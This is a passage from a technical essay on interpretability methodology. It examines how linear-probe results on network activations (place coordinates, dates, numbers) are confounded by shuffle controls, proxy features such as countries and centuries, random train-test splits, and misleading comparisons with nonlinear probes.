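With ten shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, so a convincing test needs hundreds. But the null hypothesis is that the activations have no relation at all to the quantity, so even a very weak relation can be enough to reject it. With 5,000 independent test examples, a correlation of 0.03 between predictions and true values is enough, which is equivalent to an R² of about 0.001.

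What a control tests also depends on whether the researcher retrains the probe. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) distinguishes two procedures for decoders of brain recordings. Shuffling only the test values checks whether a fitted decoder's output is related to the stimulus. Training new decoders on misaligned data and evaluating them on aligned data checks whether the original decoder learned anything beyond its built-in tendencies.

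*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". When a probe is tested on new entities, high selectivity is no stronger evidence of this than the raw R². A probe that predicts a person's birth year entirely from the style of their first name would pass the control just as easily.

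### When entities recur

The control is informative when the same entities appear in both training and test data, for example in different sentences. If a probe has memorized the random values for a share s of the test examples and predicts the mean for the rest, its control R² is s, which is the regression counterpart of Hewitt and Liang's ceiling.

How much a linear probe can memorize depends on the number of entities. If each entity has the same activation in every sentence, the control R² equals the training R² for an unrelated target, about p/(m − 1) for m entities in p dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the control R² would be about 0.51 with 8,000 entities and 0.10 with 40,000. If the probe's R² for the real quantity were 0.9 in both datasets, its selectivity would be 0.39 in the smaller one and 0.80 in the larger one, even though the network encodes the quantity in the same way.

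With only 26 entities, as in Cacioli's experiment on magnitudes, selectivity on new sentences would be close to zero even if the network encoded the numbers in perfect order. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't encode their order.

Control scores also depend on the activations, which makes it risky to rank layers or probes by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang noticed this when they compared ELMo's first two layers. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at predicting part of speech (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily in the first layer, which helps them memorize random tags.

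Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a sharper conflict in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained a sequence of artificial input vectors that led GPT-2 itself to output the part of speech, instead of training a classifier on its activations. They compared this prompting probe with two ordinary probes, using random tags and a copy of GPT-2 with random weights as controls.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random weights |
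|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
| Neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

The prompting probe is the worst of the three by selectivity but the best by the random-weights test. It learned almost nothing from the untrained network, where its accuracy was close to the 12.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues also tried the random tags on the untrained network, and all three probes did much worse there than on the pretrained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe.

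Li and colleagues give more weight to the random-weights result and conclude that prompting learns little by itself. That conclusion seems too favorable to prompting, because the artificial inputs affect the whole pretrained network, and an accuracy of 74.5% on random tags shows that the network can then learn an arbitrary list. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the activations it reads, so it is safest for comparing two probes on the same layer. If a network's later layers distinguish entities more sharply, their selectivity for a date can fall even while the date becomes easier to read.

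### Surrogates with the same smoothness

A probe can also easily get a higher R² on a real quantity than on shuffled values because real quantities usually vary smoothly, while shuffled values change abruptly between similar inputs. Neighbouring towns have similar latitudes, for example, and a character count rises steadily along a line of text. Activations often vary smoothly too, so they can match a smooth target by coincidence.

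Such coincidences have been a problem in neuroscience. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* warns that unrelated neurons can appear to encode a behavioural variable when both their activity and the variable change slowly. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* describes the same problem in recordings that drift slowly, and tests some of its results against artificial sessions.

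Smooth data contain fewer independent observations than measurements. If 10,000 consecutive measurements change noticeably only once every 100 steps, they provide roughly 100 independent observations. Chance correlations between two unrelated series like this are then typically around 0.1 instead of 0.01.

A better control is a surrogate, a made-up target that is as smooth as the real one. *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* describes how to make one for a brain map. The method shuffles the map's values, smooths them over neighbouring regions and rescales them until differences between regions grow with distance as they do in the real map. It then substitutes values from the original map to keep the overall distribution the same.

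The same method would also work for place names. Each surrogate could assign every town a value of an imaginary quantity that varies as smoothly across the globe as average rainfall or altitude, and the probe would be tested on towns outside its training data. Unlike shuffled values, these can be predicted for new towns, because nearby towns in the training data have similar values.

However, a surrogate can score high even if the network has a map. If the activations carry detailed information about location, a probe can read many smooth functions of location from them. Modell found that many US states are approximately linearly separable in Llama-2-7B's activations. A weighted sum of state indicators can approximate any surrogate made of broad patches, so such surrogates would probably score well. The comparison would then show that latitude is one of many functions of location that a probe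 can read, with no special status.

### Shuffling within groups or whole sequences

Another stricter control shuffles values only among similar examples. *Terrain signatures in Welsh settlement names* (2026) tests whether words in place names are related to the landscape, and shuffles its labels only among settlements in the same 25-kilometre block that also match in type, language and name length. Any link that arises only because regions differ survives the shuffle, so the real labels must show a stronger link than the shuffled ones. The paper notes that some spatial dependence can still remain.

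In regression, shuffling targets within groups leaves each group's average unchanged. A probe that can identify the group and predict its average will have a control R² equal to the share of the target's variance that lies between groups. This can make selectivity misleadingly small. Yuchi and colleagues' number probe has an R² of 0.998, but shuffling among numbers of the same length would give a control R² of about 0.988 and a selectivity of only 0.01. Dividing selectivity by one minus the control R² corrects for this. The corrected value for the number probe is above 0.8, which means it explains more than 80% of the variation within lengths. Garg recommends a similar correction for baselines computed from the input text.

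*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses two controls based on position. The researchers had models reason step by step, then copied single activations from the reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. Their probe predicts from an activation whether copying it will produce the right answer. Earlier activations produce the right answer more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by decoding the activation's position.

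One control gives every activation at a given position the same random label, and measures how well a probe can memorize the label for each position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, and measures how well the success rate at each position predicts the outcome. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe scored 0.84 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first control scored 0.62 and the second 0.55, so position accounts for little of the probe's success. The second control is more direct evidence of this because it preserves the success rates that the real probe might have used.

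Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shuffled whole sequences of labels. One task was to track the nesting depth of each bracket in a string, which changes by one at every step. Jiang gave each string the sequence of depths from another string, so the control labels also changed by one at every step. The real probes were right 100% of the time and the control probes about 24%. Random guessing among the 11 depths would be right 9% of the time, and the control probes did better because some depths are more common at particular positions. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* applies the same idea to brain recordings by testing whether neural activity predicts behaviour in its own session better than behaviour in other sessions.

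A study of character counts could use this design by pairing each text's activations with the counts from another text of similar length. The real probe would then have to outperform a probe trained on counts that also rise along each line and drop at each line break.

### Other functions of the same quantity

None of these controls shows whether the encoding is curved. In the population, a random value assigned to a new entity has zero covariance with every entry of the activation, whatever the encoding's shape. The best control R² is zero, so selectivity equals the ordinary R², which is 1 for both a straight line and a ten-turn helix. Smooth surrogates and grouped shuffles give a larger control R² to subtract, but selectivity still measures how readable the target is.

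Other functions of the quantity itself can provide evidence about shape. Suppose the average activation moves along a straight line at constant speed as the quantity t increases, so that it equals a + bt. The covariance between the activations and any function f(t) is then b times the covariance between t and f(t). Putting this into the formula for R² gives

R² for f(t) = (R² for t) × (correlation between t and f(t))²

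The formula holds with any amount of noise, given unlimited data and no ridge penalty. If t is uniformly distributed, its squared distance from the middle of the range is uncorrelated with t. A linear probe for that squared distance therefore has an R² of zero when the encoding of t is straight and evenly spaced. A higher R² shows that the encoding is bent or unevenly spaced.

The table gives the R² for three targets when the activations contain only the encoding. The ten steps are clusters scattered in general position.

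| Encoding | Value | Squared distance from the middle | Sine with ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Half circle | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.004 |
| Helix with ten turns | 1 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Ten scattered steps | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0 |

The R² for the value itself differs little between these encodings. The half circle shows up when the probe's target is the squared distance, and the helix only when the target is the sine. So a researcher who tries one transformed target and finds that the probe cannot read it has ruled out only one kind of bend.

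If linear probes predict the square of a value and several sines of it as well as they predict the value itself, the high R² for the value does not support the claim that the network encodes it along a straight line. The average activation may instead follow a curve through many dimensions, or each small range of values may have its own cluster. If entities recur in the data, the probe may also have memorized them, which a control that assigns each entity a random value would reveal.

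Real activations show this pattern. Modell searched for the functions of a work's release date that a linear probe reads best from Llama-2-7B, and found several, some more readable than the date itself. Likewise, the half circle's squared distance scores higher than its value. For numbers, a sine with a period of 10 is a poor control if the aim is a target we wouldn't expect the network to encode, because the sine depends on the last digit, which probes can read from several language models.

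An encoding can also violate the formula because its values are unevenly spaced. In a logarithmic encoding, for example, the average activation follows a straight line but doesn't move along it at a constant rate as t changes. Comparing the probes' weights distinguishes uneven spacing from curvature. If the average activation follows a straight line, the activations' covariance with any function of t points along b, so the unpenalized weight vectors are all parallel to Σ⁻¹b. If the weight vectors for different functions still aren't parallel with enough data, the average activation must follow a curve.

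*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) tests such questions separately. It first tests whether the average activations for different values vary more than chance would produce, and only then compares possible shapes, including a line and a helix. Transformed targets can't replace the shape comparison because, given the affine invariance, a noise-free half circle would get the same scores even if it were flattened almost to a straight line.

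## Correlated features that can stand in for the quantity

A linear probe can predict a number well even if the network doesn't represent the number itself, because the probe can use simpler properties that correlate with it, called proxy features. A place's latitude, for instance, depends heavily on its country, and the year a person died depends on their era. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem about their own results, using countries as the example.

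### A map made of countries

Suppose a network has one yes/no feature for each country and nothing else that bears on location. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The activations for Lyon and Marseille both contain the France direction. A probe can then use the weights

w = (average latitude in country 1) × (direction 1) + (average latitude in country 2) × (direction 2) + …

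and its prediction for any place is the average latitude of that place's country. A second probe can do the same for longitude, and together they put every city at the centre of its country.

The probe's only errors are the differences between places and their country's average, so the variance of its errors is the variance within countries. The total variance of latitude is the variance between countries plus the variance within them, which gives

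R² = (variance between countries) / (total variance)

If average latitude varies between countries with a standard deviation of 25°, and latitude within each country has a standard deviation of 3°, R² is 625/(625 + 9), or 0.986. With features for smaller regions, within which latitude has a standard deviation of only 1°, R² would be 0.998.

The activations in this network encode which country a city is in, but they don't arrange the countries geographically. Each country has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, so Lyon's activation is exactly as far from Brussels's as from Auckland's. The probe gets the arrangement of the countries entirely from the latitudes in its training data. A probe on the same activations could predict a country's dialling code or its position in the alphabet even better than latitude, since those don't vary within a country.

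### How much countries and centuries explain

In the world dataset, 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude lies between countries, according to Barenholtz. A predictor that is given only a place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places has an R² of 0.96 for latitude, compared with 0.88 for the probe on Llama-2-7B. For historical figures, 99.6% of the variance in year of death lies between centuries. Even a label with three values (before 500, 500 to 1400, and after 1400) gives an R² of 0.80, slightly higher than the Llama-2-7B probe's 0.78.

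These predictors use the true country or century, which the network has to infer from a name, so they show only that accurate proxy features would be enough to produce the published scores. To test whether the probe also orders places within a country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. The correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Within centuries, the same method gave 0.12 for year of death. Barenholtz concludes that Llama-2's advantage over simpler word representations comes mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

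The result for centuries is weaker evidence than it looks, because a straight but noisy timeline would produce it too. An R² of 0.78 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.5. Only 0.4% of the signal's variance lies within centuries, so the ratio there is about 0.014, giving a correlation of 0.12. The probe's errors are too large for it to order people who died within a few decades of each other.

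For places, the same calculation predicts within-country correlations of about 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude, assuming that the probe's errors are unrelated to location. Barenholtz measured correlations well below these, which is some evidence that the predictions depend on country membership as well as position. Godey and colleagues found another sign of a country effect in the Pythia models, where errors were somewhat smaller for places in countries that the training text names more often. This mild correlation could also arise because the models have learned more about places in those countries.

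Barenholtz then removed everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that a country label predicts linearly, and refitted the probe. R² fell to 0.01 or less, but the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. R² was low despite these correlations because a correlation of 0.55 explains 30% of the within-country variance in latitude, which is only about 1% of the total. Nearly all the variance lies between countries, so the original probe, which was trained to minimize total squared error, made less use of the within-country information.

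### Why random splits miss proxy features

A random split of the world dataset puts about four-fifths of each country's places in the training data, so the weight a probe learns for France from French training places works equally well for French test places. In the example above, a probe on the network with only country features would still have an R² of 0.986 on held-out places.

A similar problem affects any quantity that is spatially or temporally autocorrelated, meaning that it takes similar values at nearby places or moments. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) measures how this affects probes. The researchers gave language models long sequences generated by random processes with hidden states, then probed for the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. When a process changes slowly, consecutive positions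 have similar belief states, so a random train-test split places most test positions between nearly identical training positions.

The researchers compared this random split with two stricter ones. In the first, they trained the probe on the first fifth of a stretch of the sequence and tested it on the rest. In the second, they tested it on a different sequence. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² barely changed, from 0.986 with the random split to 0.970 and 0.976, respectively, with the stricter ones. But for one process on Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.64 and 0.74, and only the stricter splits showed R² falling steadily as one of the process's parameters increased. Part of the drop may be due to the small number of independent examples in the shorter training stretch.

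In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear readout recovers the latitude and longitude of held-out Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988. The readout was trained on a random 80% of the intersections, so most held-out ones have training examples a block away. A readout from an untrained network with the same design scored 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. The trained network's R² is much higher, but a random split can't show how much of the difference depends on having neighbouring intersections in the training data.

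Ecologists have long dealt with this by holding out whole blocks of space or time. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts and colleagues, 2017) found that block holdouts were almost always more appropriate than random splits when the aim was to predict new data or select causal predictors. If the network has only country features and the training data contains no French places, the ridge penalty gives the France direction zero weight. The probe then makes the same prediction for every French place, somewhere near the middle of the training data. If the network instead had a linear map of locations, the probe would still place Lyon north of Marseille and both of them between Spain and Germany.

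The blocks have to be large enough. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) reports that random splits inflated a standard accuracy score by up to 0.16, and that blocks as wide as the range of the autocorrelation removed most of this bias. In *CityRep* (2026), a benchmark of urban prediction, random splits inflated scores most for densely sampled quantities such as population, whose test points are likely to have close neighbours in the training data.

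*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) points out that block holdouts often make a model predict much further from its training data than it would in use, so they overstate its errors unless the samples are strongly clustered. This is a good objection when the aim is to estimate the accuracy of a map. But a probe study aims to find out whether the readout relies on a separate feature for each country, and the distance from the training data is useful for that.

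A probe can also fail a block holdout when the encoding is smooth but curved, so failure doesn't show that the network uses separate category features. For example, a probe trained only on angles from 0° to 90° of the half circle described earlier has an R² of 0.999 on that range, but it predicts 88° when the true angle is 180°.

R² is also a poor measure within a single held-out block. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) notes that a spatial split can reduce the variation among the test values. If latitude within a held-out country has a standard deviation of 3° and the probe places every town 6° too far north, R² is 1 − 36/9, or −3, even though the probe orders the towns perfectly by latitude.

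### Gurnee and Tegmark's block holdouts

Gurnee and Tegmark instead used a rank-based measure called proximity error. A place's proximity error is the share of entities whose predicted locations are closer to the place's true location than its own predicted location is. A perfect prediction gives 0, and chance gives 0.5. They chose this measure because an error of 500 kilometres matters much more on the east coast of the United States than in Siberia.

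They trained a series of probes, each with one block missing from its training data, and averaged the error over the blocks. The "random split" column gives the error for the same blocks when the training data included other examples from them. These are the results for the 70B model:

| Dataset | Block | Random split | Block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
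| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for held-out countries more than doubled but stayed far below chance, so a separate, unrelated feature for each country can't be the whole explanation. The New York probe did much worse, with an error of 0.433 for held-out boroughs, and 0.473 in the 7B model, which is close to chance.

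Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the predictions for held-out countries and states. The probes put these places in the right relative position, judged by the angle to the centre of the predictions, but not in the right absolute position. They call this "weak evidence" that the model has learned spatial features of its own, and that the probe memorizes how to convert those features into latitudes and longitudes.

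The results could not rule out a hierarchy of yes/no features that cross country or decade boundaries. For example, a network might have features for Europe, for places where people speak a Romance language and for the Atlantic coast. A probe can learn weights for all three without seeing any Portuguese towns, and those weights would put Portugal near Spain and France. Portugal's relative position would then be roughly right and its absolute position wrong, as in the plots.

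They similarly conjecture that the model's true structure is a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which the activation for a place combines the directions of its nearest reference points at several scales. From one place to the next, some directions would weaken and others strengthen, so the encoding would curve through many dimensions, like the one built from overlapping character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A linear probe could still read the coordinates well.

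Holding out a century is a weak test because the gap it leaves in the training data is only about as wide as the probe's usual error. In Llama-2-7B, where the error rose only from 0.129 to 0.133, the probe's median error under a random split was about 95 years. When the sixteenth century is missing, someone who died in 1550 is only 50 years from people in the training data.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether one probe had combined separate codes for different types of entity, such as cities and lakes. When they left a whole type out of the probe's training data, the proximity error for the 70B model rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and didn't change for historical figures. It rose more for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271, but the rank correlation remained high, so the probe still put works of the missing type in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect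 that the predictions for these works were offset because the types are not evenly distributed over time. For numbers, notation can be a similar grouping, as Yuchi and colleagues' results with probes for decimals and scientific notation suggest.

### Whole continents and longer periods

Barenholtz repeated the test on Llama-2-7B with larger blocks, holding out each of five continents in turn, and calculated R² over all the held-out predictions together. R² fell from 0.89 under a random split to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. For the Americas, the median error in longitude was 152°. Guessing the middle of the other continents would give a similar error, and so would a linear probe on a map that wraps around the globe. The readout therefore doesn't extend to new continents, but either a set of regional features or a curved map could produce this result.

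The results for time are better. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with nearly equal numbers of people. R² over the held-out periods was only 0.19, because the probe was wrong by centuries at both ends of the range. But for the period from 1600 to 1814, the median error was 97 years, even though the training data had a gap of more than two centuries. Always guessing the median training year would miss everyone in that period by roughly 200 years or more. The probe therefore places people from a missing period between earlier and later ones. A straight timeline, a gentle curve, or a set of overlapping features for different eras could all produce this result.

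Predictions from GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from how often words occur near each other in text, had a median error of 183 years for the same period. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, and Barenholtz represented a name by averaging the vectors of its words. Llama-2's activations contain more precise information about dates, but ordinary word associations also help predict dates in a missing period to some extent.

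### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A different approach is to measure how well proxy features alone predict the target, and then to credit the network only with what its probe adds. In October 2026, Garg proposed reading each probe score against two reference points:

- The floor is the best R² that a chosen set of simple inputs can support.
- The ceiling is the best R² that the complete input can support.

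The headroom is the gap between them, and a probe is scored by the share of it that it recovers:

share recovered = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested the idea on a small transformer that combines the results of several simulated studies, where both the floor and the ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the studies became noisier, the data contained less information about one quantity, and the probe's R² for it fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore recovered about the same share of the range between them (78% before and 82% after), so the lower R² is not evidence that the network's representation had got worse.

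Garg's spelling baseline is the floor for Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets. It uses counts of two- to four-character sequences in each name. Garg trained ridge regression, gradient-boosted decision trees and a small neural network on these counts, selected the best of the three on validation data, and scored it on the original test set.

| Dataset | Spelling floor (95% interval) | Headroom recovered, 7B | Headroom recovered, 70B |
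|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59–0.62) | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 (0.05–0.28) | 75% | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 (0.43–0.47) | 21% | 54% |

Spelling predicts location partly because some names include it. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". For New York, the 7B model scores below the floor and the 70B model scores about level with it, which fits the near-chance results for held-out boroughs.

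How the data was split also affects the floor. Songs, films and books have the lowest floor, possibly because splitting the data by creator keeps a decoder from using what it learned about a creator's other titles. The world dataset has no such grouping, so its floor of 0.61 may depend partly on patterns that neighbouring places share.

The percentages are approximate. The character counts contain almost all the information in the name, so in principle the floor would come close to the ceiling with unlimited data. Garg acknowledges this and interprets the floor as what a decoder can learn about spelling from the probe's own training examples. The headroom above the floor then covers whatever the language model adds through its earlier training or its computation.

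Garg could not estimate the ceiling for these datasets and set it to 1. This can only lower a positive share of recovered headroom, because the true ceiling is below 1 when inputs don't fully determine the answer. A headline, for example, rarely reveals its exact date. If the true ceiling for headlines were 0.85, the 70B model would have recovered 74% of the headroom instead of 54%. A better spelling decoder would raise the floor and so lower the share. Comparing the probe directly with the floor removes the dependence on the ceiling but not on the spelling decoder.

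### What survives the correction

Llama-2's scores for places in the world and the United States clearly hold up, as do its scores for the dates of songs, films and books. The evidence for historical figures is weaker but still substantial. The evidence for headlines depends heavily on model size, and almost none remains for New York.

Word associations can set a much higher baseline than spelling. Barenholtz found that the GloVe vectors for eastern place names are closer to British spellings such as "learnt", while those for western ones are closer to the names of American universities. Barenholtz also tested vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, a similar method that learns a vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it. For the places and people that have such a vector, these gave an R² of 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with about 0.90 and 0.82 for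 Llama-2-7B on the same items. If the Wikipedia vectors are used as the floor, Llama-2 gains about half of the headroom above it for places and a tenth for dates. The comparison unfairly favors the Wikipedia vectors, since someone has already matched each name to the right article and the datasets come largely from Wikipedia.

Associations of this kind can vary gradually instead of forming sharp categories like countries. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that regularities like this shape the vectors in word-embedding models, and use them to explain why historical years form a smooth curve and why linear probes can read the coordinates of cities. A network can therefore acquire a gradual,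 ordered encoding from word statistics alone, but that encoding can still be curved.

Recovering headroom doesn't show that an encoding is straight either. The floor and ceiling depend only on the inputs and the target, so subtracting one fixed number from R² and dividing by another can't add information about the geometry of the activations. The network with only country features contains no map, but if it identified every country correctly, its R² for latitude in the world dataset would be 0.96. That is 90% of the headroom above spelling, more than Llama-2-70B recovers.

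A floor based on the true country would be a stricter test. For latitude, this floor would be 0.96, which is higher than the Llama-2-7B probe's 0.88. But this comparison penalizes the probe for every mistake about the country, so it can hide information about position within countries. Garg describes an alternative that gives the probe both the simple inputs and the activations, and measures how much the activations add. Barenholtz's within-country correlation of 0.55 suggests that the activations would explain about 30% of the variance that the country label leaves unexplained. Countries that cover a wide range of latitudes and have many places in the dataset count most towards this figure. Modell found that US states are separated, so features for states and provinces could account for much of the 30%.

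## What a comparison with nonlinear probes adds

Researchers often support a claim of linear encoding by also fitting a nonlinear probe to the same activations. This probe, usually a small neural network, can fit curved functions of the activations. If it predicts the quantity no better than the linear probe does, they conclude that the probed network encodes the quantity linearly.

Gurnee and Tegmark made this argument for space and time. Their nonlinear probe had 256 hidden units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the activation's entries, or zero if that sum is negative. For Llama-2 70B, its R² on world places was 0.926, compared with 0.911 for the linear probe. The table gives the nonlinear probe's held-out R² minus the linear probe's.

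| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | +0.016 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
| US places | +0.020 | −0.001 | +0.005 |
| New York City places | −0.015 | −0.007 | −0.047 |
| Historical figures | −0.010 | +0.014 | +0.004 |
| Songs, films and books | −0.042 | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| News headlines | −0.097 | +0.011 | −0.007 |

They call the improvement minimal and take it as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least make them linearly decodable. The argument is still common. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) calls a truth signal "dominantly linear" because a nonlinear probe scored only 0.037 higher than a linear one on a classification measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

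### When the nonlinear probe scores lower

The nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one in 9 of the 18 comparisons. For headlines in the 7B model, its R² was 0.467, against 0.564 for the linear probe. A linear relation can't explain this, because the nonlinear probe can copy any linear probe with two of its hidden units. If one unit receives the linear probe's output z and the other receives −z, subtracting the second unit's output from the first's gives z. With unlimited data and perfect training, the nonlinear probe would therefore do at least as well as the linear one.

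The nonlinear probe's shortfall must come from too little data or imperfect training. On the 7B model, it has about a million weights, compared with 4,097 for the linear probe, and the headlines dataset has only 28,389 examples. These problems lowered its R² on headlines by at least 0.1. If the best nonlinear readout had an R² of 0.65, they would have lowered it by 0.18, and the comparison doesn't show which happened. A nonlinear probe's failure to beat a linear one is therefore weak evidence that no nonlinear relation exists.

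*Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) has the same weakness. It compares linear and nonlinear probes at 19 layers of four audio-language models. The nonlinear probe's accuracy ranged from 4.1 points below the linear probe's to 0.4 points above it, and was 1.0 points below on average. The paper infers that linear accuracy is close to the ceiling for any probe, but a nonlinear probe that usually does worse can't establish a ceiling. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a neural network also did worse than a linear classifier on sparse word counts, and the paper warns that a more flexible probe isn't always stronger.

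A researcher can check whether the nonlinear probe is good enough by training it to predict the square of the linear probe's output. The activations determine this target exactly, so a low score would mean that the probe could also have missed a similar curve in the real quantity. Trying several probe sizes also helps. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) does this for probes that use a robot-control model's activations to estimate how much of a task remains, and repeats each fit on shuffled labels.

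Small positive gaps also deserve more attention, because even a strongly curved encoding can produce one. On world places, the nonlinear probe did better in all three Llama-2 models and removed 13% to 19% of the linear probe's remaining squared error. R² rose by 0.015 to 0.020, while a noise-free half circle would produce a gap of only 0.014. The gains are therefore large enough to be compatible with that much curvature, but they don't show that the models encode places on half circles, since a nonlinear probe could also do better by identifying countries more sharply.

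### What a true gap of zero means

Suppose that sampling and training were perfect. Let m(h) be the average of the target y over all inputs with activation h. No probe can have a lower mean squared error than m(h), and the linear probe's error splits into two parts:

E[(y − w·h − b)²] = E[(y − m(h))²] + E[(m(h) − w·h − b)²]

The first part is the error of the best possible probe. The second is the extra error from using a linear one, so

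gap in R² = E[(m(h) − w·h − b)²] / Var(y)

The gap is zero only if m(h) equals w·h + b for the activations in the sample, meaning that the expected target is an affine function of the activation there. This condition concerns decoding and doesn't determine the shape of the encoding.

The table applies the formula to some of the noise-free encodings from earlier sections.

| Encoding | Linear R² | Best possible R² | Gap |
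|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, even spacing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Helix with ten turns, target is height | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten scattered steps | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Half circle | 0.986 | 1 | 0.014 |
| Straight line, logarithmic spacing, 1 to 1,000 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Full circle, cut open | 0.61 | 1 | 0.39 |

On the helix, the linear probe recovers the height exactly, so a nonlinear probe cannot improve on it, even though the encoding makes ten turns. The scattered steps also show no gap between the two probes, because the activations contain no information about position within a step. The same is true of the network with only country features. The logarithmic encoding, however, shows a large gap even though it lies on a straight line.

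The gap in R² between the linear and nonlinear probes also depends on the range of the sample. For a quarter circle the gap is about 0.001, so a nonlinear probe can appear to add nothing when the dataset covers only a short stretch of a curve.

Noise can create a small gap between the linear and nonlinear R² on the helix. Suppose the height entry has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the two circular entries have none. The linear R² is about 0.995. A nonlinear probe can reach about 0.999 by using the noisy height to identify the turn and the circular entries to find the exact position within it. The gap is only 0.004 even though the helix makes ten full turns.

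A straight, evenly spaced encoding can have a much larger gap than that if the data is clustered. Suppose half the works in a dataset date from very close to 1960 and half from very close to 2010, and the activation is the date plus normally distributed noise with the same variance as the dates. The linear R² is 0.5, but the best nonlinear probe reaches about 0.55 by predicting dates closer to the two clusters. The gap of 0.05 comes entirely from how the dates are distributed.

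### Curvature that the probe direction meets

In *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation*, Lutterbach, Hoy and colleagues (2026) measured which part of a curved representation affects a linear probe. They took activations from five pretrained image networks for 86,471 galaxies and probed them for brightness, redshift, stellar mass and how smooth each galaxy looks. To estimate the surface on which the activations lie, they trained a second network to compress each activation to 16 numbers and reconstruct it.

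Near any point h₀ on such a surface, the activation is approximately

h(u) ≈ h₀ + Ju + ½B(u, u)

where u is the position along the surface, J gives its slopes and B its bend. A linear probe's output is then

w·h(u) + b ≈ w·h₀ + b + w·Ju + ½w·B(u, u)

Only the part of the bend that points along w affects the predictions. On the helix, the bend always points towards the central axis, at right angles to w, so w·B is zero and the curvature has no effect on the predictions. On the half circle, part of the bend does point along w, which is why the probe's residuals form an S-shaped wave.

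Curvature that the probe meets isn't necessarily harmful. Because of it, a linear function of the activations can be a curved function of position on the surface, which helps if the target curves in the same way. Lutterbach and colleagues tested this in 512 neighbourhoods of 2,048 galaxies each, by removing the bend from the probe's predictions and leaving the rest unchanged. With a tuned ridge penalty, keeping the bend gave the better fit in 93% to 100% of neighbourhoods, depending on the network and the target. (They treated separately the bend that comes from scaling all activations to the same length.)

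They then corrected the mismatch between the probe's bend and the target's. In each neighbourhood of one network's activations, they used half of the galaxies to adjust the probe's weights along the directions in which the surface bends, and tested the result on the other half. This raised local R² by 0.006 to 0.010. Curvature accounted for less than half of the gain (0.002 to 0.004), and the rest came from structure that the estimated surface had missed. For embeddings of molecules, the same correction removed 18% to 22% of the local error for three of four properties, and curvature accounted for about half of that gain.

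The small gain for galaxies measures how much of the target's curvature the linear probe failed to match. It doesn't show that the surface is nearly flat, because the surface could bend sharply in directions unrelated to the target without changing the result.

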